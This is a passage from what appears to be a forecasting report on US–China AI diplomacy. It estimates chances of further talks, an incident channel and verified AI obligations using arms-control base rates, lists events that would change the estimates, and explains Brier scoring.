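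Seven coded statements restrict armed forces, weapons programmes or state hackers, or open them to inspection. Only the nuclear agreement between Argentina and Brazil led to verified action, which gives a small-sample average of 19%. An AI obligation that passed the third question's test would be more specific than most of those statements, and specific texts more often include checks. Doubling the odds to account for this gives 32%.

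The 32% chance assumes that an obligation exists, and none does yet. The governments would probably have to agree on one by the end of 2029 to leave time for a check. Under the third forecast, there is a 30% chance of some joint text by the end of 2028, and another year might raise that to 40%. Perhaps half of such texts would cover only the incident channel, so the chance of a suitable obligation is around 20%. Multiplying this by 32% gives a forecast of about 6%.

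Export controls may offer the easiest route. Since 2004, an arrangement between the two governments has allowed American officials to visit some Chinese buyers of controlled goods to confirm how they use them. These visits would not count, because the obligation has to be new and about AI. But if Washington allowed larger sales of AI chips in return for a Chinese promise about their use, officials from both countries would already know how to organise a visit. AsiaOne quotes Bessent saying that Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips, so the offer may be less attractive to Beijing than it would have been in 2025.

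### A checked multilateral obligation

The fifth question has the same rule, except that at least ten countries, including the United States and China, must accept the obligation. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the United States signed, would not qualify because China has not joined.

None of the four AI summits since 2023 produced a text that committed both powers to something specific about how they build or use AI. Zero in four gives a small-sample estimate of 10%, used here as the chance that such a text exists by the end of 2029. In Budlong's list of arms control agreements, 12 of 48 (25%) both took effect and had agreed checks, which lowers the chance to 2.5%. A 60% chance that the first check then takes place by the end of 2030 seems generous, and it brings the forecast to 1.5%, rounded to 2%.

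The deadline is demanding, since even the agreement to phase down HFCs entered into force more than five years after the first presidential statement. China wants a wider group involved, and the Chinese commentator's goals for the dialogue include bringing in more countries' views. But Trump prefers to deal with Xi directly.

### Does AI have any precedent?

These starting rates may not apply to AI at all, because they come from agreements on technologies as different as missiles and refrigerants. Three differences between those technologies and AI suggest that the true chances are lower than these rates.

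Private companies develop most advanced AI, while governments owned the missiles they promised to destroy. A president who wants to keep a promise on AI may first need a law, which the companies may oppose. This makes the promise harder to keep but not impossible. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed international inspectors into private chemical plants since the 1990s.

AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Between a summit and a signed agreement, better training methods could let developers reach a dangerous capability with far less computing power than a limit on chips was meant to control. The agreement could allow regular revisions, but each one would reopen the bargaining.

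Hidden software is the most serious of the three. Unlike an SS-20 missile, a finished model can be copied onto a few drives in minutes, so inspectors who watched the original being deleted could not know whether a copy survived. Most verification proposals therefore concentrate on training and chips. The ease of copying also limits what any agreement could achieve once a model exists.

Both governments have reason to fear an AI accident, which could make agreement easier. Thorbecke notes that the new version of China's AI safety framework, published in September 2026, explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI systems, and adds that a party so concerned with control has little wish to let AI act unchecked. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI developer Zhipu, has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation. On the American side, Bessent said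 the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

Fear can also encourage a race if each side believes that being ahead is safest. Bessent has argued that American companies need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Fear of nuclear accidents led to hotlines and warning centres fairly quickly, while limits on weapons took much longer.

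The supply of AI chips is unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Their sales records would give inspectors a more convenient place to start counting than nuclear inspectors have ever had. But both companies are in countries friendly to Washington, so China might regard a system based on these records as American surveillance. The count also becomes less complete as China makes more of its own chips, so it may be better to agree on an inventory soon than to wait.

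The objection that AI has no precedent is serious for the fourth and fifth questions but matters little for the first two, because neither the speed of AI nor the ease of copying it prevents officials from meeting or answering a telephone. Some differences between AI and past technologies would raise the estimates and others would lower them. Since nobody has measured these differences, the forecasts have wider ranges to account for them, but the estimates are unchanged. A forecaster who rejects every past case must still base an estimate on something, and intuition about a technology without precedent is not obviously a better basis.

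### Comparing other forecasts

No Metaculus question or prediction market appears to match any of these five questions closely enough for a direct comparison. Small differences in wording can change how a question resolves. For example, a market on whether Trump and Xi would "reach an AI deal" in 2026 could have paid out in September based on two separate readouts, which would not satisfy the third question. Expert surveys don't offer a direct comparison either. One of the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 researchers when AI would reach various milestones and how dangerous it might be, but not whether governments would agree on anything.

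The closest published judgements are expressed in words rather than numbers. Shortly before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, advised readers to expect little agreement. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) warned in its headline against either relying on the two leaders or dismissing them. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but narrower cooperation possible.

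Campbell came closest, since within days the presidents announced a dialogue and a channel but no limit on AI. Still, all three pieces can be read as partly right, because "little agreement" also fairly describes what happened, and this is a good reason to attach numbers to forecasts. The five estimates here are broadly in line with Campbell's view, with high chances for talks, even chances for a channel, and low chances for anything that both restricts AI and lets a rival check compliance.

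### Events that should change the estimates

Forecasters should decide in advance how they would react to news, because people can easily read any development as support for what they already believe. The new estimates below are also this report's own, and each assumes that nothing else has changed.

| Event | Question | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The presidents announce a date for an AI session in Miami on 14–15 December | Another session | 93% |
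| The Miami summit ends with no mention of a session | Another session | 75% |
| The trade truce lapses on 10 January and both sides restore their controls | Another session | 60% |
| The same | Working channel | 40% |
| Both governments name the offices that will run the channel | Working channel | 70% |
| Neither has named an office by September 2027 | Working channel | 25% |
| The two militaries sign their crisis-communication memorandum, but it omits AI | Joint text | 35% |
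| Washington and Beijing publish a shared definition of a serious AI incident | Joint text | 55% |
| Officials from one country visit an AI data centre in the other as a trial | Checked US–China obligation | 20% |
| A new American president ends the dialogue in 2029 | Checked US–China obligation | 1% |
| Both powers join formal negotiations that include verification | Checked multilateral obligation | 8% |

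A serious AI accident is the hardest event to assess in advance. If both governments saw it as an accident, it could push them toward an agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline, and the chance of a joint text might rise to 45%. If one government blamed the other, the accident could end the talks, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended those on nuclear stability. The forecast should change only once it is clear how both governments have interpreted the accident.

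Warm words at a summit should change forecasts very little, because leaders offered plenty of them before promises that failed as well as before ones that succeeded. Days after his administration had tightened chip restrictions, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem, according to China Money Network. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) covers China's statement in September that it was willing to continue the AI dialogue. That statement is slightly more informative because it names the activity, but the first forecast already assumes this willingness.

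### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to score such forecasts is a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the two governments hold another AI session by June 2027, the 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they don't, it scores 0.64. A forecaster who said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

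Under this rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the session has an 80% chance of taking place expects a score of 0.16 by saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). If they said 100% to sound decisive, they would score 0 if the session took place and 1 if it didn't, for an expected score of 0.20.

Five questions are far too few to show whether a forecaster is any good, and the last two will be especially uninformative. If no checked US–China obligation exists by the end of 2030, a forecast of 6% will score 0.0036 and a forecast of 2% will score 0.0004, a difference too small to show which estimate was better. Forecasters could learn faster by asking a similar question after every summit, such as whether the next promised meeting takes place within a month of its date. The two governments make enough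 such promises to provide several results a year.
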